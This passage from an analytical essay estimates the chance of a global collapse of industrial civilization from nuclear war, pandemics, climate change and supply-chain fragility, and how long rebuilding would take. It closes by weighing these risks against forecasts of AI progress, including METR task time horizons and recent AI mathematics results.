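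The largest war in the table may also be unrealistically large. The National Academies committee proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible large exchange and thought countries would more likely use about half their arsenals than all of them. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 2,000 would produce nearly 70 million tonnes, still above the level at which Xia's team found that crop production halves. There would be less soot if many of the warheads hit missile silos and bases away from cities.

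Even in the worst case, civilization might not collapse everywhere. In the simulations, Australia could still feed itself because its wheat harvest held up, and New Zealand suffered less than most countries. Together they have about 33 million people and their own mines, power stations and universities, but they import most of their machinery and medicines.

### Pandemics

A pandemic leaves the machines intact. To end industrial production, it would have to kill or frighten away enough workers to stop deliveries of electricity, water and food, and the shortages would then have to kill or scatter the people who could restart them. A power station needs only a small staff, but training replacements takes years.

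This chain could break early, because people avoid one another when a disease is deadly, and some islands and remote regions would close their borders in time. Air travel spreads infections faster than in the past, and an older population is more vulnerable, but vaccines and disease surveillance reduce the danger. Some of the worst epidemics in history struck people with no immunity to a disease that was common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. A disease would have to be new to everyone to do the same to today's connected world. The Black Death showed that even an enormous death toll isn't enough by itself to cause collapse.

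Forecasts of ordinary pandemics are a poor guide to the risk of one that could bring down civilization. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated a 22 percent chance per decade of a natural pandemic that kills more than a million people in a year. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than 800 times that many deaths.

### Extreme climate change

Severe warming could cause harvests to fail in several food-exporting regions in the same year, make outdoor work deadly in parts of the tropics, and flood ports. Governments might then ban food exports or fight over water and migration. A breakdown of trade or a major war could bring down industrial civilization, even though the heat alone would not.

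The main reason to doubt that warming would end industry directly is that it takes decades, so farmers can change crops and cities can move or build defences. The National Academies committee contrasts this with nuclear war, where the cold would arrive too suddenly for people or ecosystems to adapt. Much of the world's industry is also in cool regions that would stay habitable.

Considering climate change separately, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave a 1 percent chance that it would be a necessary but not sufficient cause of human extinction by 2100. Conflict was prominent in their scenarios. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have neglected warming of 3°C or more, so low estimates partly reflect a lack of research. If warming mostly acts by making war more likely, a careful forecaster's estimate of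 the risk of war already includes much of warming's effect, and adding a separate climate risk would count that effect twice.

### Long failures of electricity or trade

A severe solar storm or an attack on the grid could destroy many of the large transformers that high-voltage networks depend on. Water pumps and fuel stations would stop, and backup generators would run dry within days. Repair crews would soon lack fuel and working phones. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, often with a wait of two years or more, and their factories need electricity too.

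Damage to power grids would cause a global collapse only if it were severe on every industrial continent at once. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, but most of the world's grids kept running. Operators who get some warning can reduce the load on their equipment, and undamaged countries can build replacement equipment for damaged ones. A cyberattack could reach more countries at once, but it would leave most generators and power lines in working order.

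A long halt in trade would do damage more slowly because each country would keep its own equipment. The danger is that countries would run out of parts and materials they cannot make. Factories would use up their stocks, then strip some machines to repair others, and finally abandon whole processes. Large economies could replace many imports within a few years, but small ones might never do so.

### How a partial loss can spread

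Interdependence could turn any of these disasters into something much larger. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, starts with a system that needs every one of its components. If component i has a chance Fᵢ of failing in a given period, and failures are independent, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)...(1 − Fₙ)

A factory with 100 essential inputs, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, has a 63 percent chance of stopping that year. If every input also has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Backups reduce the risk this much only if they don't share a weakness with the inputs they replace.

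Carmakers discovered such a weakness after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. They had taken precautions against shortages, and they bought their metallic paints from several companies. But according to Manheim, all of those companies bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut. The precautions failed because the carmakers had checked only their direct suppliers. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 percent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same companies one step further back.

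The shortage was also easy to survive. Buyers could choose other colours, and the pigment factory reopened within about two months. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues estimated in *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) that the whole disaster, including the disruption that spread from firm to firm, took about half a percentage point off Japan's economic growth in the following year. Most of Japan and nearly all of the rest of the world were unharmed and could help with repairs.

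This kind of rescue depends on spare capacity, which can run out abruptly. Suppose ten regions each make a tenth of the world's fertilizer, and all run their plants at 90 percent of capacity. If one region loses its plants, the other nine can replace the missing output, but only by running at full capacity. If three regions lose theirs, the world is 22 percent short of its usual supply, however well the other seven cooperate. The shortage then spreads through the same trade links that would have carried help. Some farmers get no fertilizer, harvests fall, and governments have a new reason to close their borders.

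### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Nick Bostrom's earlier "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that humanity may eventually invent something that devastates civilization by default. Manheim adds that harmless inventions could do the same by accumulating.

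His reasoning is mostly economic. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so it ignores part of the harm that its failure would do to others and spends too little on reliability. Specialized suppliers are cheaper, so more firms rely on the same few. Firms also lose the ability to return to older methods as they scrap old machines and the workers who could run them retire. A dairy farm that has moved its records to an online service may not know what feed to order when the service fails.

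Moderate spending on safety can make matters worse. It makes failures rarer, so engineers keep adding connections for longer before a breakdown reveals the problem, and that breakdown spreads further.

Manheim says his argument fails if new technology favours robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if growth makes resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap, or if engineers become good at finding hidden weaknesses. Computer networks are a possible counterexample because they have grown enormously and remain reliable. He replies that engineers designed them to survive expected faults, which doesn't protect them from unexpected ones. He answers the objection that competition between firms provides backups by arguing that markets are becoming more concentrated.

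A more serious problem is the word "indefinitely". Any constant risk above zero makes collapse almost certain if we wait long enough, so the hypothesis matters for a delayed singularity only if fragility rises substantially within the next century or two. Manheim gives no rate. Recent experience also suggests that economies can adapt more than his model of essential components implies. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021 and cut off its pipeline deliveries the next year, but German firms used less gas and the country found other suppliers. However, this was a single shock to a rich country with willing trading partners, so it is weak evidence about how economies would adapt to a war that destroyed the partners too.

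*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) treats interdependence as one contributor to a catastrophe among others. This seems the better way to use Manheim's idea. Supply chain failures are unlikely to destroy civilization on their own, but after a war that ruined three continents, they could end industry on the rest.

### What forecasters expect

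The most thorough attempt to put probabilities on global catastrophe is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster saw a 9 percent chance that more than 10 percent of the people alive would die within a five-year period by 2100, while the median expert saw a 20 percent chance. Rose Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' answers by cause: 4 percent for nuclear weapons, 2.1 percent for AI, 1.8 percent for natural and engineered diseases combined, and 0.05 percent for disasters with no human cause.

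The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same threshold again in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median AI expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10 percent. If AI progresses slowly, the chance of one caused by AI falls to 2 percent. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters whether nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a much lower threshold and a shorter period.

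Comparing these answers requires a hazard rate. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over T years corresponds to an annual hazard rate of

−ln(1 − p)/T

A 10 percent chance per century works out to 0.105 percent a year, close to the 0.1 percent you get by dividing by 100. Dividing is less accurate for larger probabilities. A 50 percent chance per century works out to 0.69 percent a year, while dividing gives 0.5 percent.

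| Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2022 | Same | 20% | 0.29% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 15% | 0.22% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

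The 2022 superforecasters' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all imply a hazard rate between 0.10 and 0.14 percent a year, so a constant rate fits them well. A constant rate fits the newer AI forecasts badly because, if AI progress is rapid, the experts' answers imply an AI-related risk of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards.

All of these numbers should be read as rough estimates. More than half of the experts who joined the 2022 tournament dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually worried about catastrophe. Four months of argument changed few minds, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a parallel survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1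 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages.

We can't yet tell from track records whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even people with excellent records can disagree greatly about rare events. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

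Nuclear risk is hard to estimate partly because forecasters disagree about what to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* explains that most started from a base rate of zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero set an upper limit with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of years without the event and is a shortcut for the calculation applied earlier to global collapse. This gives 3.9 percent a year, more than 30 times the superforecasters' estimate for all catastrophes combined.

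Surveys that ask people to choose the top risks avoid this problem because they don't ask for probabilities. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 18 percent of respondents selected geoeconomic confrontation as the top risk for 2026, which shows how many were most worried about it but not how likely they thought it was.

### From mass death to the loss of industry

Almost no survey covers the chance that the world will lose industrial technology for a century. If a tenth of humanity died, it would be the worst disaster in history, but about 7.5 billion people would remain, roughly as many as in 2017, and they could still have nearly all of the world's factories.

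The tournament gives a rough lower limit on the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end industry worldwide. Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.074 percent, about one fifty-fourth of their figure for a nuclear catastrophe. For nuclear experts, the ratio was about one in 15. A catastrophe could destroy industry everywhere much more easily than it could kill nearly everyone, so the chance of losing industry after one should be higher than these ratios. A range of 5 to 30 percent seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

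Catastrophes caused by AI should be counted separately, because machines that defeated humanity might carry on its research without interruption. Excluding these catastrophes lowers the superforecasters' total to about 7 percent by 2100 and the 2026 experts' total to about 5 percent, or between 0.07 and 0.09 percent a year. Raising the top of that range to 0.15 percent to allow for the nuclear experts' gloomier views, and multiplying by 5 to 30 percent, gives a hazard rate for global collapse of about 0.004 to 0.045 percent a year, or 0.4 to 4 percent a century. People could also use AI to cause a collapse, and a long failure of electricity or trade might destroy industry before it killed a tenth of humanity. A plausible range that includes these routes is 0.4 to 10 percent a century.

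The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, mostly because nobody has studied how often mass death would lead to the loss of industry. The risk will also change from year to year. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median expert thought that six practical measures, including a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, would together halve it.

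## How long it would take to rebuild after a collapse

Recovery time depends mostly on how far society falls. After a war that wrecked many factories but left others running, people could rebuild within decades. They would need much longer if nobody could make engines or electricity any more, and longer still if they had also stopped farming.

| What people lose | Years until basic industry returns | What sets the pace |
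| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of their industry | 10 to 50 | Spare parts, investment, trade |
| All industry, but not farming | 100 to 400 | Skills, population, energy, political order |
| Farming as well | 300 to 4,000 | Literacy, climate, perhaps luck |

Basic industry here means steel, machine tools, engines and electricity, roughly what western Europe had in 1900. The ranges are rough judgements, and those in the bottom row could easily be several times too high or too low.

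Hiroshima shows how fast people can repair damage. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people there, according to the video channel A Happier World. But the endnotes to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* put the city's population at 357,000 by 1955, against 255,000 to 343,000 before the bombing. A bank reopened within days, although fire had destroyed most of its records and staff had to take customers' word for their balances. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. After a global disaster there would be less outside help, but a region that can still make machine tools can use them to make the other machines it needs. Rebuilding would probably take less than a century, which is too short to count as an interruption.

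Countries that industrialized quickly suggest a lower limit on how long a farming society without industry would take to rebuild. Japan had almost no modern industry in 1868 and was building its own battleships by about 1910. But it bought foreign machines and hired foreign engineers, whereas survivors of a global collapse would have only ruins, books and their own memories. The first countries to industrialize had to invent everything, and they took about 200 years to get from the first commercial steam engine to widespread electric power. Survivors might be faster, or they might spend a century or two in disorder before they started rebuilding.

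A worldwide loss of farming is harder to imagine. About two thirds of the developing world's three billion rural people live on farms smaller than two hectares, and many of them already grow food with few machines. Ending farming everywhere would probably take something like several years without harvests, in which people ate their seed and most farmers starved.

### Rodriguez's estimate

The most detailed public estimate is by Luisa Rodriguez, who worked on it in 2019 and 2020 under Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist whose book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors could rebuild technology. She published the draft more than two years later, warning that it was rough and that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she had come to think lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

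Rodriguez assumes that the survivors revert to hunting and gathering, but she expects farming to return within years if the climate permits. The first time, industry took about 10,000 years to follow farming. She treats industrialization as having the same chance of happening every year. If the average wait is 10,000 years, there is a 90% chance that industrialization would come between 500 and 30,000 years after farming returns.

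Rodriguez's published range doesn't match her stated assumption. She says that she set the parameters so that industrialization "happened in 50%" of re-run histories, which would make 10,000 years the median wait. The mean would then be 10,000/ln 2, or about 14,400 years, with a range of 740 to 43,000. Her published range instead fits a mean of 10,000 years and a median of 6,900. In her pessimistic version, a tenth of histories industrialize as early as ours did, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

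She then estimates how much faster survivors would be than the first farmers, using five factors:

| Factor | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural resources and surviving goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied | 2.7 | 90 |

Rodriguez says in a footnote that she added these factors, but adding them gives 8.6 to 17.5. Her speed-up of 3 to 90 times comes from multiplying them. Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

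These ranges overstate the uncertainty in the speed-up, because reaching either end requires all five factors to be at their extremes together. If the factors vary independently, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90 percent chance that the speed-up is between about 7 and 36. The ranges also omit chance variation in when industry appears, because Rodriguez divides only the average wait by the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty in both the speed-up and the timing, her best-guess assumptions give a median of about 430 years, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 2,400. Her pessimistic assumptions give a median of about 3,900 years, with a range of 260 to 22,000.

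Thirty years is far too short for people who start as hunter-gatherers. The estimate assumes that industry has the same chance of appearing every year, whether farming began one year ago or 9,000 years ago. But British engineers relied on metalworking, printing, clockmaking and mathematics that people had developed over millennia. Survivors who kept even some of this knowledge would start much closer to the end of that process than the beginning.

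Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the other four factors together could slow the pace of rebuilding by nearly half or speed it up as much as ninefold, and the best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. To justify giving this factor a large value, she asks how much sooner people would have left the Middle Ages if they had understood the scientific method. But the scientific method is knowledge as much as an institution, and books can preserve it. So her total may be about right even if surviving institutions help far less than she supposes.

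### Books and the people who understand them

Some books would almost certainly survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 700,000 in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* give a lower figure for such countries, at least 230,000, but either number would be plenty. About 80,000 libraries are in countries with extremely dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

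It is less certain that survivors could use what the books contain. The officials who tried to rebuild Su Song's clock had his illustrated book and still failed. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that library books may explain how industry makes something today, but not how to build up to that from nothing. While writing *The Knowledge*, he collected about ten gigabytes of manuals on simple technology that people can build and repair locally. He found 80 percent of it useless and perhaps 5 percent superb.

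The designer Thomas Thwaites learned how much unseen work goes into a finished product when he tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports that the toaster worked for thirty seconds. The Long Now Foundation is assembling a Manual for Civilization, a collection of the knowledge people would most need to rebuild.

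Unwritten skills are lost when the people who have them die. Suppose a pandemic kills 99 percent of humanity at random. If 100,000 people knew a trade, about 1,000 survive, enough to teach others. If only 100 people knew how to adjust a certain chipmaking machine, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none of them survives. If any do survive, there are probably only one or two, perhaps on different continents. If the survivors' ages are spread evenly between 25 and 65 and they train no successors, half will have reached 65 within 20 years and all within 40. Rodriguez likewise expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died.

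People may not copy a technology even when an example survives. Builders largely gave up concrete after the fall of Rome, and Rodriguez dates its return to 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome stood the whole time. On the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, people lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations. Rodriguez answers that neither society had anything like modern libraries. This is a good answer for germ theory or crop rotation, which a reader can apply at once, but a weaker one for toolmaking, which takes years of practice.

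### Scrap, machines and seeds

Metal would be easier to get than it was the first time. Kirsch (2020) points out in *Running out* that nearly all the metal people have ever mined is still available, whereas burning uses fuel up. The world has very roughly four tonnes of steel in use per person, so if 1 percent of people survived, there would be about 400 tonnes for each of them. Dartnell regards even badly corroded metal as rich ore, so smiths could still smelt the frames of collapsed skyscrapers a thousand years later.

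Surviving tools could save far more time than surviving steel. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but someone who salvages a good one from a lathe can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. Newer equipment may be less useful. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours worries about tractors that need a computer to diagnose faults or regular updates from the internet.

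Survivors would also inherit crops improved by thousands of years of selective breeding. Many commercial farms plant hybrids, whose saved seed gives a poor or uneven next crop, so Dartnell recommends keeping granaries of older varieties that farmers can replant every year. Survivors could fertilize their fields with manure for nitrogen, wood ash for potassium and crushed bones for phosphorus. Rodriguez thinks one worker farming well at this level could feed five others. This is optimistic, since about a third of England's workers still farmed in 1800, but even that share would leave most people free for other work.

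Rebuilding would depend on the climate. Rodriguez's later worry about warming is serious because high temperatures would last for many thousands of years. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) estimates that current policies will most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, and puts the chance of 6°C well below 1 percent. He would expect about 7°C if people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover. According to MacAskill's notes, even with 15°C of warming, temperatures in North America, Europe and China would stay below the level that kills the major food crops. Extreme heat could still ruin many tropical farms and slow recovery everywhere, but farming would probably remain possible in some regions.

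### Regrowing the population

If 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, as many as lived around 2500 BC. Early farming populations grew by only 0.04 percent a year, and at that rate the survivors' descendants would need about 6,300 years to reach a billion:

ln(1,000/80)/0.0004 ≈ 6,300

If their population grew 1 percent a year, the survivors would need about 250 years, and at 2 percent about 130. These faster rates are plausible if people have enough land and still know to keep sewage out of their drinking water. They would also have to want large families, but they might keep the preference for small ones now common in much of the world.

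Basic industry doesn't need a billion people. Great Britain had about 7 million when it began to industrialize, though it could trade with many more. Being scattered would be a greater problem for the survivors than being few. Eighty million people in a few connected regions could support specialists such as lens grinders and chemists, but the same number in villages all over the world might not.

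### Whether a second industrial revolution would have enough energy

Miners and drillers took the most convenient coal and oil first. Dartnell thinks a recovering society would struggle to get much oil, because what remains is hard to reach. The argument for pessimism about coal is based on how the first steam engines were used. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* describes the first commercial one, in 1712, which burned coal to pump water out of a coal mine so miners could reach more coal. It turned less than 1 percent of the fuel's heat into useful work, so it was worth running only where coal was almost free.

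In an Aeon essay that also appears in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether anyone would have tested such wasteful prototypes without cheap coal. He also doubts that people could have developed petrol engines without learning from steam engines first. If he is right, a society without easily accessible coal might remain at the level of watermills indefinitely. Do the Math similarly suggests that high technology may be possible only temporarily, during the fossil fuel age.

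But plenty of coal remains near the surface. Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, an open pit that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. *Should we buy coal mines* gives a newer figure of 66 million tons a year, which still exceeds Britain's 1850 output. Halstead estimates that the remaining recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and people have burned only about half a trillion so far. Extracting much of the remainder would require modern equipment, so the coal in open pits matters more to survivors than the total amount of fuel left.

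Dartnell is less pessimistic than the essay suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that he had assumed there was no coal in order to explore a collapse a century or two from now, or a recovery far from any open-pit mine. In the essay, his answer to whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

Charcoal could replace coal in furnaces. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels* (Lall, 2015) summarizes Dartnell's main example, Brazil, where blast furnaces run on charcoal from eucalyptus trees. Britain's 50 million tons of coal in 1850 contained about 1.25 billion gigajoules of energy. A hectare of managed woodland yields perhaps 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, or 90 gigajoules. Replacing all that coal with firewood would therefore take roughly 14 million hectares, equal to three fifths of Great Britain's area but only about 0.3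 percent of the world's forests. Making charcoal wastes at least half the energy, so furnaces would need at least twice as much woodland for the same heat.

In a depopulated world, forests would spread over abandoned fields within a decade or two. Wood could therefore support an early industrial society, but not one like ours, because replacing today's fossil fuels would take more woodland than the planet has. As the population grew, timber near towns would become scarce, as it did in Elizabethan England.

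By then people could generate much of their electricity from water and wind. A generator needs only magnets, copper wire and something to turn it. Rodriguez cites researchers who fitted one to a traditional windmill and got over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than half the average American's total energy use. Dartnell thinks Scandinavia and Canada, which have both rivers and forests, would be among the most likely places to industrialize this way. Survivors would also know which engine designs worked, so they could skip the most wasteful prototypes if they had the tools to build better ones.

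Scarcer fuel would therefore probably slow recovery from a collapse this century but not prevent it. Recovery would be harder after another hundred years of heavy coal mining, or after several collapses. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less sure about many times. MacAskill once proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, and some supporters saw this as a way to save fuel for rebuilding. After about 50 hours of work on the idea, Halstead estimated that shutting the North Antelope Rochelle mine for the length of a 20-year lease would cost over 6 billion dollars, if the authorities allowed it.

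### Whether the first industrial revolution was luck

Farming began independently in several regions, including the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This strongly suggests that people will invent it again whenever the climate is stable enough. Industrialization began only in Britain, but as Rodriguez points out, we should expect a single case even if industrialization was almost inevitable. By the eighteenth century, trade and travel linked most of the world, so British methods spread before anyone else could develop their own.

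The Americas were cut off for long enough to be a partly separate test of how long farming societies take to industrialize. People there had farmed for about 9,000 years by 1500, and no society was close to industrializing. The chance of seeing no industry after 9,000 years is 41 percent if the average wait is 10,000 years, which is Rodriguez's best guess, and 90 percent if it is 90,000 years, her pessimistic assumption. The Americas therefore favour the pessimistic assumption by about two to one. The Old World favours her best guess by six to one, since the chance of industry within 10,000 years is 63 percent on her best guess and 11 percent on the pessimistic assumption. But the Old World evidence should count for less than that, because only people in an industrial world would be likely to do this calculation.

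Historians disagree about how close Rome and Song China came to industrializing. Some think a large market of people with money to spend is enough, in which case both might have industrialized if their booms had lasted. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of experiment. Song China was closer than Rome, because its workshops had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. In the first century AD Hero of Alexandria, an engineer in Roman Egypt, described a ball that spun as steam escaped from it, but it did no useful work. Probably neither society came very close, since neither had a practical steam engine or the experiments on air pressure that led to the first one.

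Much of this luck would matter less the second time. Survivors wouldn't have to discover air pressure or guess that engines were possible, because they could examine broken ones. They would still need a reason to build engines. One theory of British industrialization is that high wages and cheap fuel made it worth replacing workers with machines. After a collapse, scarce labour and nearly free scrap metal would encourage people to use machines, but fuel might be expensive.

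Some survivors might reject the technology that ruined the old world. Rodriguez expects this to slow recovery by at most 10 percent, because stopping recovery would require every group to reject that technology for centuries. A group that kept its guns and tractors would probably outgrow its neighbours.

### From regained industry to advanced computers

A society with steel and electricity would still be far from a singularity. The first public power stations opened in 1882, and the first commercial microprocessor came 89 years later, in 1971. That chip had 2,300 transistors, while a leading AI chip in 2024 had about 208 billion, an increase of about 26 doublings in 53 years. At the original pace, a rebuilding society would need about 140 years to get from electricity to modern AI chips.

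Survivors with good records could avoid many of the dead ends. They would know that silicon works, which impurities to add and roughly how to print a circuit with light. But Dartnell stresses that silicon is hard to purify, and he doubts that survivors could jump straight to solar power, because solar panels need silicon nearly as pure as computer chips do. Chipmaking also needs a large market to pay for it. The rich countries that bought most of the early chips had roughly 700 million people. If 80 million people survived and the population grew by 1 to 2 percent a year, it would take 110 to 220 years to reach that size. Much of this growth could happen while people were still rebuilding basic industry.

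This last stage would plausibly take 80 to 200 years. Adding the time to rebuild basic industry gives a total of about 200 to 600 years if people lose industry but keep farming, and 400 to 4,200 years if they lose both.

Archives could shorten the last stage if they held complete instructions for making chips, but chipmakers keep many of their methods secret, and textbooks leave out the adjustments that make a process work. Instructions for a 1970s chip factory would be more useful at first than those for a current one, because survivors could build the simpler equipment sooner. Software is easier to save. In 2020 GitHub stored a copy of much of the world's open-source code on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, in the Arctic, where the film should last for centuries.

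Working computers could help much earlier. Many AI models are available to download, so copies might survive in many places, and one that could answer an engineer's questions would partly make up for the loss of teachers. A server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, or 88,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which two of Rodriguez's converted windmills could generate on average. But the hardware would wear out. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, half would be gone in 14 years. Spare chips in dry storage would last longer, but other parts age even when unused, and flash memory gradually loses its data. Surviving computers would therefore help most in the first few decades, while skilled people were still alive to work with them.

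## Whether AI will arrive before an interruption

Population decline would take decades to bring innovation near a halt. A global collapse could come in any year, but by the range given earlier its chance is at most about 0.1 percent a year. AI that can do research without people will probably arrive before either if it takes ten years or so, but it may not if it takes another century. Whether an interruption comes first therefore depends less on the average forecast than on the chance that AI takes far longer than most forecasters now expect.

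### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers and researchers to do tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do half of everything people do in two hours. The tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times also come from people who are new to the project and so work more slowly than its regular staff.

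In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working year in the autumn of 2028.

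Outside checks support the trend more than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size changes the projected date by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked, but the best models passed the 30-minute mark long ago.

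The slowdown that some people expected has not come. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth is still tenfold a year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

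Single measurements can mislead in either direction, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a guess that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The guess looked far too low a month later, when METR measured about 12 hours, but with the year nearly over it looks about right.

It is much less clear what a long horizon implies for research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

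### Proofs and inventions

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that these included 90 of the 500 most important open problems, and that the model tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly one in eleven. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) adds that 127 of the solutions came with code for a computer to check. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* recounts that in November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge together proved the Riemann hypothesis.

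OpenAI's model had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, in September. It took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They warned that companies using open problems to test their models may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. OpenAI hasn't revealed which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics are still hard for it.

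Solving such problems is research by any ordinary standard, but research also includes posing problems and deciding which are important, which people had already done in these cases. A model can also attempt thousands of proofs and keep the ones that a checker accepts, whereas someone who wants a better battery has to choose what to try and wait for experiments.

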